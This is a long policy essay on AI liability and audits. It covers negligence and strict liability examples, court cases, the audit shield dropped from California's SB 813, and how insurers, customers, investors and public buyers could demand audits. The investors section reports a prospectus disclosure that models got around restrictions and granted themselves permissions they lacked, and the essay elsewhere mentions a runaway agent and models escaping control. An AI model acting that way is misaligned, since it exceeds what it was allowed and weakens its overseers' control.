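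Suppose a developer can spend $20 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm from 5% to 1%. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for the harm even if it was careful. Its expected cost is $50 million without the safeguard (5% of $1 billion) and $30 million with it ($20 million for the safeguard plus 1% of $1 billion), so it should buy the safeguard.

A developer with only $300 million can't lose more than that. Its expected cost is $15 million without the safeguard and $23 million with it, so it saves money by leaving the public at risk. The safeguard is worth buying only for a company with more than $500 million to lose. The largest developers could pay $1 billion, but a catastrophe might do $100 billion of harm or more, and then even they would have too little reason to prevent it.

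Weak lawsuits reduce a developer's incentive to buy the safeguard, just as a lack of money does. If victims would win less than half the time, even a rich developer would save less than $20 million by buying it. Victims might lose because no court has yet decided what a careful AI developer must do. They also have to prove causation, which is hard if a hacker used several models and their own skill. Customers, unlike strangers harmed by the model, may have accepted terms that limit what they can claim. In April 2025 California's Supreme Court ruled that a contract can't limit damages for willful injury, but businesses can still agree to limit many claims for ordinary carelessness.

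Under negligence rules, judges sometimes test whether a developer took reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Here a $20 million safeguard would prevent $40 million of expected harm, so leaving it out would be careless. A developer that buys the safeguard spends $20 million and owes nothing more. One that skips it can expect to pay, on average, $50 million multiplied by the chance that a court finds the omission and blames it for the harm. Buying the safeguard is cheaper if that chance is above 40%. An audit report might be the best evidence that the developer left it out.

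### American law and recent cases

No federal statute settles who pays when AI causes harm, so most claims depend on state law. In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains. Most states also impose strict liability for defective products. But courts disagree about whether software is a product, and people harmed by a defective design often have to show that a safer design was feasible.

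In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Google and the companion chatbot maker Character.AI to proceed. Garcia's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with one of Character.AI's chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed either point.

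The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They alleged that the company had cut safety testing short to release GPT-4o sooner. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had not caused the death and that the boy had broken its terms of use, which told users that they relied on ChatGPT's answers at their own risk. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Terms of use are a weaker defense in that case because Adams was not the user.

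In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an embezzler. The court ruled this way partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them, and because Walters had not shown what a more careful developer would have done. An audit against a recognized standard could have provided that comparison and might have helped either side.

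These cases all concern what a chatbot told someone. None involves a catastrophe, in which a criminal might use a model to harm thousands of people or a model might act without anyone's instructions. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from using one likely defense, that an AI caused the harm autonomously (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025). Developers can still dispute causation on other grounds.

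A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would go much further. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for physical, financial and psychological harm. Courts could not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limited liability. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", victims would not have to prove that a better one existed. The draft would clear up much of the uncertainty about duties and contracts, but a developer with $300 million still couldn't pay $1 billion in damages.

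### European law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Companies can't use contracts to exclude this liability. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or causation if the victim shows that the one being presumed is likely.

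The directive protects only individuals and covers death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. A hospital that lost money because a model shut down its network would have to rely on national law, which often requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

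European courts have started to hold developers responsible for what their models write. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. The order was an injunction, so it gives little guidance on damages.

The directive gives private audits no special legal effect. A court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules relevant to the harm, but doesn't presume that a product is free of defects because it follows them. An audit showing compliance could therefore help a developer argue that its model was safe, but the court could still find the model defective.

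### Five possible legal effects

The law could give audits no weight, or it could let a favorable audit end a lawsuit. The table compares five options for the $20 million safeguard under negligence rules. It assumes that the audit catches a missing safeguard 30% of the time, that a developer releases its model even after failing the audit, and that victims then win 80% of their cases. The other chances of winning are guesses, chosen to show how the options differ.

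| Effect of passing | What happens in court | Victims' chance of winning if the audit missed the problem | Developer's expected cost of skipping the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The audit plays no part | 80% | $40 million |
| Evidence of care | The jury weighs the audit with everything else | 60% | $33 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes the developer was careful until the victim produces evidence against it | 55% | About $31 million |
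| Affirmative defense | The developer wins by proving that it passed, unless an exception applies | Near zero | $12 million |
| Full immunity | The court dismisses the case at the start | Zero | $12 million |

The developer buys the safeguard under the first three options, because skipping it would cost more than its $20 million price, but not under the last two. Immunity also saves the developer most of its legal fees and might cover even deliberate wrongdoing, which an affirmative defense usually doesn't.

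The result depends heavily on how often the audit catches a missing safeguard. If passing removes all liability and failing leaves strict liability in place, the developer's expected cost of skipping the safeguard is $50 million multiplied by the chance that the audit catches the omission, so the safeguard saves the developer money only if that chance is above 40%. Nobody has measured how often frontier AI audits catch such omissions.

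Even a better audit might not be enough if the developer can retake it. Suppose the audit catches a missing safeguard 60% of the time, and a developer that fails can install the safeguard and then pass. Installing the safeguard at once costs $20 million, while waiting to get caught costs $12 million on average. If developers wait, the chance of the harm is 2.6%, compared with 1% if they all installed the safeguard at once. A long delay before the second audit would make waiting less attractive.

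Protection from lawsuits is also worth the least to the developers with the fewest assets. For the company with $300 million, the protection is worth at most $15 million, so the company would never spend $20 million to earn it, even if the audit caught every omission.

American courts already treat good industry practice as evidence of care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings, and the barges they were towing sank. Few tugs carried radios, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be careless. The same reasoning would let a jury find that an AI developer did too little even though it passed an accepted audit.

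Compliance with a standard or approval by a regulator can have a stronger effect, shielding a company from some legal claims. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses an affirmative defense to some data-breach lawsuits if they follow a recognized cybersecurity framework. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked state-law claims about the design of a heart catheter because the Food and Drug Administration had approved it. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each such application, and manufacturers could not choose a more lenient agency. METR's spring review of one section of an Anthropic report would be a much weaker basis for the same protection.

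### How SB 813 lost its shield

California considered several of these options before it enacted SB 813. The March 2025 version of the bill gave an affirmative defense against claims for injury and property damage if a state-designated private body had certified the AI model or application. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and advised companies to consider certification in their legal planning.

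The Senate Judiciary Committee found that the defense would protect businesses and users as well as developers, unless they had caused the harm intentionally. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. Businesses would also have a reason not to examine certified products, because knowing about a danger might help prove intent.

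The certificate only had to be valid at the time of the injury, so the defense would have been just as strong even if the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate. A certifier could also have designed its plan for one part of the AI market and then certified products in another. For example, the bill would have allowed a body that understood medical chatbots to give legal protection to the maker of an armed drone.

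Consumer lawyers and business groups both opposed the proposal. Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards, and that victims should keep their rights when the standards were bad. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet objected to vague criteria and to the lack of industry participation in the certifying bodies, even though their members might have benefited from the defense.

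McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care, for developers only, and the committee then approved the bill 10–0 on April 29, 2025. This was a larger concession than it may seem, because the presumption would have added little to an ordinary defense. Someone who sues for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness, and under the amendment any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could overcome it. The presumption would have helped even less in a strict liability case, where the developer's care is not at issue.

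The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that the presumption could make trials more complex, and that each day in court costs the state about $10,500. It also suggested that the presumption might encourage more people to sue, which seems unlikely for a rule that favors defendants. The committee held the bill on May 23, according to Plural Policy, and it went no further that year.

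By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the liability clause. The Senate floor analysis on GovBuddy does not list it among the bill's provisions, although an old cost estimate in the same document still mentions the presumption. The analysis gives no reason for the change, which may have been a response to opposition. Consumer Attorneys and several consumer and children's groups had opposed the shield in 2025, but none of them appears among the opponents in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), dated July 1. Removing the shield probably removed their main objection. TechNet still opposed the bill, and in January it complained that the new version lacked clear incentives.

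Amendments made in July added the rule that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the amendments only to stakeholder feedback, so it isn't clear who asked for the rule. The enacted law keeps the rule with one change. The rule now covers audits that follow a standard "identified" under the law, instead of one "published" under it, because the state would no longer write its own.

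The final wording, as given on GovBuddy, doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO, and it applies to businesses that modify or use AI as well as to developers. It makes relevant "the fact that an audit has been performed", whether the result was good or bad. A developer could cite the audit to show that it had looked for problems, and the victim could cite its findings. Another clause prevents liability "solely" for missing a standard, so victims can still use that failure alongside other evidence.

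This mostly restates what courts would have done anyway, but it stops a developer from claiming that the audit settles the case. In the table's terms, the law moved from treating an audit as an affirmative defense to treating it as evidence of care, so the developer still has a reason to buy the safeguard.

### The argument over shields

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer now at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues for a liability shield in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that chose to join a private certification system supervised by the government would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. They would lose this protection if they acted recklessly or deceitfully, and the government could revoke the license of a certifier that ignored violations.

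This is narrower than SB 813's original defense, and it addresses a real problem. A general-purpose model has millions of users, and a developer can't foresee everything they will do. Courts would define the developer's duties slowly, case by case, with juries that already knew how badly things had turned out. A certifier can require a safeguard before anyone gets hurt. Where the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets, lawsuits are already a weak incentive, so society gives up less by limiting them.

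Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, argued in the January floor analysis on GovBuddy that certifiers could adapt their oversight as technology and risks changed. It compared certifiers to the private body that sets US accounting standards. Fathom also had an interest in the outcome. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it was one of probably only a handful of organizations qualified to be certifiers.

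Vaccines offer the best precedent for a liability shield. In the early 1980s, lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the US market. In 1986 Congress sharply restricted such lawsuits but also created a compensation fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, so that people with serious injuries could collect without proving that anyone had been careless. Neither Ball's proposal nor the first version of SB 813 included such a fund.

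Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers should face strict liability for the unusual dangers of advanced AI. Because no company could pay for the worst outcomes, Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

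In the running example, the developer has $300 million and ignores the other $700 million of a $1 billion harm. Suppose the same weakness also causes small accidents, which are five times as likely as the catastrophe, so the safeguard cuts their chance from 25% to 5%. If a court adds $140 million in punitive damages after each small accident, the developer's average cost is $50 million if it skips the safeguard and $30 million if it buys it, the same as for a company that could pay in full.

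The plan faces legal obstacles. The Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's loss, and $140 million would be 14 times the loss from a $10 million accident. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Some catastrophes may happen without smaller accidents first, which would leave courts nothing to punish beforehand.

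As Weil's reasoning shows, though, a shield's main weakness is that it removes liability from companies that already face too little of it. The Senate Judiciary Committee adds that once a developer has its certificate, it has little financial reason to keep looking for new dangers. This matters because users discover new abilities in AI models long after release. And a developer that picks its own certifier may pick a lenient one, as Gujarat's polluting plants could.

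Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* also urged lawmakers not to set expectations too early about who should certify developers. Ball and Weil both contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues that warns against a liability gap, though contributors did not have to endorse all its claims.

For now, the case against shields is stronger. A shield would require the public to trust audits more than courts before anyone knows how often audits miss serious problems. The best argument for a shield is that developers need a reward for voluntary audits, and that argument is much weaker once audits are compulsory. Fathom itself welcomed the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to undergo assessments and offers them no shield. If legislators later offer one, they should limit it to harm from customers' misuse, test auditors with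 planted flaws first, and make developers pay into a fund for victims.

### When a finding becomes evidence

Companies also fear that an honest audit will help someone sue them. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over a crash in which a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the tank's weakness, and the company knew of cheap fixes. In the Raine case, the parents say in their complaint that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. Records like these can prove that a company knew of a danger, which is often the hardest thing for a victim to establish.

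This can discourage developers from seeking an audit even though it makes them act on its findings. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would reduce the expected harm to the public from $50 million to $10 million. If the developer skips it, victims would win 30% of the time if nobody had documented the omission, and 90% of the time if an auditor had. Without an audit, skipping the safeguard costs the developer $15 million on average, so it skips it. After a critical report, skipping would cost $45 million, so it pays the $20 million. The audit reduces the expected harm but costs the developer an extra $5 million plus the auditor's fee, so the developer would rather avoid an audit if it is voluntary.

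A company might try to keep a report secret by having its lawyers hire the auditor. This often fails if the company would have needed the report anyway. In 2020 a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, partly because the bank had business reasons to commission it. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to protect financial auditors' working papers from the tax authorities, because an independent auditor serves the public as well as the client. The same objection would probably apply to protecting the working papers of a frontier AI auditor who publishes conclusions for outsiders.

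Some laws create an audit privilege, which keeps certain findings out of court. Oregon created one for companies' environmental audits in 1993, and more than 20 states adopted similar protections. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals report medical errors to safety organizations without exposing the reports in most malpractice suits, though patients can still obtain their ordinary medical records. Another federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits, but lawyers may use the facts its investigators gathered.

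The hospital and transportation laws work because they protect the analysis and leave the facts available. Separating the two would be harder with AI, where the test result may be the only record of the danger. If an auditor discovers that a model helps with a biological weapon, that finding would be the central fact in any later lawsuit. A broad privilege would also defeat the purpose of an audit meant to inform outsiders.

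The US Environmental Protection Agency opposed the state privileges and instead waives most of the penalty when a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly, generally within 60 days. The findings stay available to everyone, and people who were harmed can still sue. A similar rule for AI could bar victims from using a finding to prove negligence if the harm occurred during a short, fixed repair period. The developer would have to have started repairs at once and restricted the dangerous feature until they were done. After the deadline, the report would count fully as evidence. Federal courts already apply related logic when they refuse to treat repairs made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence.

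Privilege makes the most sense for voluntary internal reviews, because companies could stop doing them. Where the law requires an outside audit, the developer can't avoid the report by choosing not to investigate, and the fear of a lawsuit mostly encourages it to fix what the auditor found.

### What the FRONTIER Act leaves to state courts

The FRONTIER Act would produce a lot of this evidence. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the IVO must list every deficiency it finds and recommend corrections. The developer then has 14 days to describe in writing what it will do about them. Both must keep the full report and supporting materials for at least five years, and the developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days. The exemption from freedom-of-information requests covers only what the government holds, so victims could still ask a court to order the developer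 to produce its own copy. A developer that rejected a recommended safeguard in writing would have a hard time claiming later that it was unaware of the danger.

The bill has no rule on how much weight a favorable assessment should carry, so state courts would decide. They should be careful about giving one much weight, because a model with large benefits can pass the federal test without a cheap safeguard that a jury would expect under negligence rules.

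The bill doesn't mention state tort law but would probably leave it in place. Its ban on new state obligations for AI developers covers only risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, and it exempts "generally applicable laws" that do not target those companies, such as ordinary negligence and product liability law. Even a state law imposing strict liability on AI developers alone might survive, because it would require them to pay for harm, not to disclose, audit or report. SB 813's rule on audit evidence should also survive, since it doesn't require developers to do anything.

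The bill could block particular tort claims. It bars any "other requirement" in the three areas, and the Supreme Court has sometimes treated a tort duty as a state "requirement", as it did in the catheter case. If victims argued that a developer should have warned the public about a dangerous ability or hired an outside tester, the developer could reply that the state was imposing a new duty to disclose or to audit. The victims would answer that the duty to take care is old and applies to everyone. They would have the better argument, but establishing that could take years of appeals. Congress could avoid this by adding common-law tort claims to the list of laws the bill preserves.

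The immunity for IVOs could also reduce what victims collect from developers. In some states, a jury can assign part of the blame to someone the victim can't sue, and the other defendants don't have to cover that part of the damages. If a jury put 30% of the blame on a careless but immune IVO, victims in such a state could lose up to $300 million of a $1 billion claim, even if the developer could pay all of it. Congress could prevent this by making developers cover any share assigned to an IVO they hired.

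## Insurers, customers, investors and public buyers

AI developers depend on insurers, customers, investors and often public buyers, any of whom could insist on an audit before doing business with them. Miles Brundage expects insurers and large companies to do so without waiting for legislation, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance startup that would profit if this happened, helps fund Brundage's institute, AVERI.

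| Source of pressure | What it wants to know | What it can withhold | Whether a frontier developer would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | How likely and how large claims are | Cover, or a lower premium | Barely, while policies are small |
| Business customers | Whether the product works and protects their data | Sales | Yes, if many large customers asked at once |
| Investors | What could destroy the value of their shares | Capital | Yes, but few seem to ask |
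| Public buyers | Whether the product is safe, secure and lawful to use | Contracts | More for the prestige than for the money |

### How insurance could reward an audit

An insurer can charge an audited company a lower premium, exclude risks that nobody has examined, or make an audit a condition of cover. It needs some tool of this kind because a company that expects an insurer to pay has less reason to be careful, a problem called moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to control risk outweigh this effect. Trout works for AIUC, which did not fund the research.

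Suppose a developer buys $50 million of cover and has a 4% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The insurer expects to pay $2 million a year. If an audit and the repairs it prompted halved the risk, the insurer could cut the premium by $1 million, which is roughly the price of a moderate-assurance audit. That saving would matter little to a developer with $5 billion in revenue, because it is only 0.02% of that revenue. With $20 billion of cover and a 1% chance of a full claim, halving the risk would be worth $100 million a year, which is large enough to matter to the developer.

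Only the smaller policy is realistic. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, covers AI model errors for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies in any industry have no more than $20 billion of cover.

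Insurers could influence developers more by requiring an audit as a condition of cover than by offering a discount for one. Trout reports that developers can hardly do business with large companies without general liability and cyber insurance. If those policies required an audit, a developer might agree to one to keep its customers, even though the policies would pay for only a tiny part of the losses from a catastrophe.

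### Exclusions and specialist policies

Most insurers are not yet in a position to ask for audits, because they won't commission an audit of a risk they haven't noticed. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither include nor exclude them, Hindustan Times reports.

Insurers are changing how their policies treat AI, mostly by adding exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The second removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes coverage for injury and damage under the part of a policy that deals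 with products and completed work.

By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states (Bloomberg Law, *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*). State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damages (Allen 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). But insurers often file an exclusion long before they use it. AIG, for example, told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans yet to apply the exclusions it had filed (AI Central, *The coverage gap*). In October, Marsh, the largest insurance broker, warned insurers that it would steer clients away from those that impose AI exclusions.

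Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) adds that few cyber policies exclude AI so far. A company in Hugging Face's position could probably claim on its own cyber policy after an attack by a runaway agent. The agent's developer might struggle to claim on its policies, which often require a wrongful act by the company or a defined kind of system failure.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to quickly approve or refuse insurers' requests for exclusions. Approval may do more for audits, because a business that loses cover has a reason to buy a specialist policy from an insurer that examines AI. Armilla, for example, tests a model before insuring it and may refuse uses such as medical diagnosis, according to ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?*. AIUC has written a standard for AI agents and offers insurance for products that auditors have checked against it. From January 2027,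 Cowbell will insure small and medium-sized American businesses against mistakes by the AI agents they use, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

These products are mostly for companies that use AI or sell applications built on it. The tests behind them estimate how often an AI system will make mistakes, which is much narrower than a frontier audit. No insurer appears to have announced a policy that requires a frontier developer to let auditors examine the whole company. However, Bloomberg Law notes that some specialist policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. This restriction is useful because a developer with such a policy would need a new assessment whenever it changed the model, which would keep its audits up to date.

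Directors' and officers' insurance protects executives who face personal lawsuits. David Sacks, an investor and member of a White House task force on AI, pointed out that if staff reported a safety problem internally under the voluntary industry accord, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny that protection. This risk might lead executives to fix problems faster, or to discourage staff from writing them down.

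### Large, connected and unprecedented losses

Insurance works best when many clients face similar risks and few suffer a loss in the same year. An insurer might sell $10 million policies to 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a full claim each year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 10 claims a year, or $100 million, and would get more than 20 claims in fewer than one year out of 500.

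Now suppose all 1,000 businesses rely on the same AI model, and their only risk is a 1% chance each year that it fails for all of them at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails. It has to keep that $10 billion available, and if investors want an extra 5% a year for putting the money at risk, premiums must rise by $500 million, five times the expected claims. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but he worries about this kind of connected failure.

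Ordinary policies also exclude many of the events that frontier audits are meant to prevent. Trout says they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Insurance did not fully cover even the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

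Insurers would find it hard to price the risk of AI catastrophes because none are on record, but it may not be impossible. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, cites nuclear power as a precedent. In the 1970s insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), which proved roughly right. A government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000. The precedent is encouraging, but it is limited because frontier models change much faster than reactors.

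Trout wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients. If six developers shared losses equally, a $12 billion accident at one would cost each of them $2 billion, so each would have good reason to want the others audited. But a careless developer would pay only a sixth of the cost of its own accident, so without audits the mutual could make it more reckless. Because the mutual would inspect its own owners, it would be more credible if it hired outside auditors and published their findings.

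Developers may prefer to insure themselves. Google and Microsoft already use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive has little power to make its parent accept an audit, so Trout suggests that the law require large developers to insure against specified catastrophes and bar them from using captives to do so. Some people in the industry would rather have the government bear the largest losses. This would remove much of the incentive that insurance is supposed to provide, unless the government charged riskier developers more.

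### Evidence from cyber insurance

Cybersecurity is the closest test of whether insurers can improve the safety of a fast-changing technology, and for about two decades the results were poor. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, conclude that cyber insurers did little to reduce their clients' overall risk. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that often missed how a client had set up its defenses. They based most premiums on a client's revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security saved little on insurance.

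Insurers also seldom checked the answers. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) found only one case in which an insurer had refused cover because a client had not kept up promised protections. It took this as a sign that most insurers never audited their clients, though some disputes may have ended in private settlements. Insurance professionals interviewed for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) said they gathered little or no information between selling a policy and renewing it a year later.

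Insurers' ignorance of security was only part of the reason. Woods explains in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that clients and brokers looked for the insurers with the lowest prices and standards, so an insurer that understood security risked losing business if it acted on that knowledge. An AI insurer that required a $1 million audit could easily lose its client to one that only asked for a questionnaire.

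In 2019 and 2020, ransomware attacks caused far more claims than insurers had expected. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many premiums and becoming stricter. Trout reports that they now scan clients' systems continuously and agree on certain protections to require, such as a second proof of identity at login. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, also finds that insurers influence their clients' security, but warns that market conditions may weaken this influence. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that most policies still encourage clients to manage the consequences of attacks.

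Trout also defends cyber insurers' ability to set prices. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet claims that year came to only 32% of premiums. This is good evidence that the business was profitable but weak evidence that clients were safer, because an insurer can make money by charging every large company a high price. Trout replies that even crude premiums discourage risky activity if they rise with its scale. That may be true of AI too, but premiums give a developer no reason to buy an audit if the audit doesn't lower them.

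Insurers can even discourage investigation. Trout, like Schwarcz and Wolff, describes lawyers supplied by cyber insurers who limited what investigators recorded or shared after an attack, fearing that the information would help someone sue. An AI insurer might similarly prefer that its client have no written audit of a dangerous model. Trout thinks only laws that require disclosure and clearly assign liability can solve this.

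Judging by cyber insurance, AI insurers will probably not demand serious audits until they have lost a lot of money. But audits of frontier developers are meant to prevent the events that would cause those losses.

### Business customers

Large companies already ask software suppliers for outside assurance, usually a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls over data and security. Anthropic has also been certified since January 2025 under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. These documents help a bank decide whether to trust a supplier with its records, but they don't establish whether a model could escape control or help someone build a weapon.

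Public examples of a customer requiring anything deeper are scarce. Most contracts are confidential, so some customers may have asked privately, but developers would have a commercial reason to advertise an audit that won them business. Customers may also prefer a promise of compensation to an audit. Sellers notes that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. A bank with such a promise would have less reason to press for an audit, even though the promise would be worth little if a catastrophe bankrupted the developer.

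One customer also has limited power. If it spends $50 million a year with a developer that earns $5 billion, it provides 1% of the revenue, and the developer can probably afford to refuse its request. Twenty such customers would provide 20%. An industry group could write a standard request for them, and each company could decide for itself whether to adopt it, since an organized boycott might break competition law.

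Even then, customers would mainly ask about harm to themselves, such as wrong doses or leaked patient records at a hospital. They are therefore more likely to improve audits of reliability and data security than audits of catastrophic risk.

### Investors

Investors lose money if a disaster ruins the company, so they have a reason to care about catastrophic risk. But a shareholder who invested $10,000 can lose only $10,000, however much damage the company does. If the possible profits are large enough, investors can benefit from accepting a small chance of catastrophe, even though doing so may be terrible for everyone else.

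Anthropic's share sale is an early test of how investors respond to warnings. The company disclosed the limits of its insurance, and also that models had got around restrictions and given themselves permissions they did not have. Bloomberg Law reported that investors ordered six times as many shares as were available. The warnings did not leave the company short of capital, though investors may have read them and decided that the shares were still worth the price.

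US law requires a company selling shares to the public to disclose its major risks. Accountants check its financial statements, but the law doesn't require an outside expert to check what it writes about AI safety. The banks that sell the shares could ask for a safety audit, because investors can sue them over a misleading prospectus unless they made a reasonable investigation. The auditor's report would help a bank show that it had investigated.

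An auditor might refuse to take part, however, because anyone who agrees to be named in a prospectus as the expert behind part of it can also be liable to investors for that part. A small evaluator would take on a risk far larger than its fee. A bank could instead commission a confidential report before the sale to inform its own decision, but the public would not see it. If banks or investors have required such reports from frontier developers, they have rarely said so.

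### Public buyers

Governments can ask about harm to outsiders because they are responsible for protecting the public. Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require frontier audits, with the strictest rules for areas such as health and defense. An agency would specify the assurance level, the risks to cover and the accreditation the auditor must have. A developer bidding for a hospital contract might have to supply a moderate-assurance report less than a year old. The contract could require a new review after any major change to the model and let the agency suspend payment if the developer refused. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

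The US government already buys cloud computing in a similar way. Under FedRAMP, a program that began in 2011, a cloud provider hires an accredited assessor to check its security, and any agency can then reuse the result. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but the first authorization has often taken more than a year and cost the provider over $1 million. In its first 13 years the program authorized only about 350 services. In 2025 it introduced a faster, more automated process and gave priority to AI products. An AI audit requirement would face the same pressure to be fast, since slow audits would delay agencies' access to the latest models.

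Federal authorization hasn't guaranteed security. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud, even though the company had held federal authorizations for years. A government review board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Agencies kept using Microsoft, which they could not easily have replaced. A government that depended on one developer's models would likewise find it hard to enforce an audit requirement.

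The Defense Department's experience shows the risk of letting suppliers assess themselves. It asked contractors to score their own compliance with a list of security controls, on a scale from −203 to 110. One contractor, MORSECORP, gave itself 104 in 2021. A consultant hired by the company later put the score at −142, but MORSECORP did not correct its report for almost a year. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle claims that it had misled the government.

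The department's solution is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which requires outside assessments of contractors that handle sensitive information. It announced the program in 2019 but scheduled the main phase of outside assessments to start in November 2026. The department expected about 76,000 companies to need an outside assessment every three years, at a cost of more than $100,000 each, including related paperwork. In late 2025 there were fewer than 100 approved assessment firms. If 100 firms shared the work equally, each would have to finish about 250 assessments a year, or one every working day. The handful of frontier developers would need far fewer audits, but far fewer people are able to audit them.

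Federal rules for buying AI are less demanding. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterward. A December 2025 memo directs them to obtain documents such as usage policies and model descriptions from suppliers of language models, mainly to check that the models are truthful and politically neutral. None of this guidance requires an outside audit of the developer. Congress went a little further that month by telling the Defense Department to build on its existing programs and write security requirements for the AI it buys. Those could cover model tampering and the theft of model weights, which are an important part of a frontier audit but far from all of it. Among the states, California has asked bidders since 2024 to disclose generative AI on a standard form that they fill in themselves.

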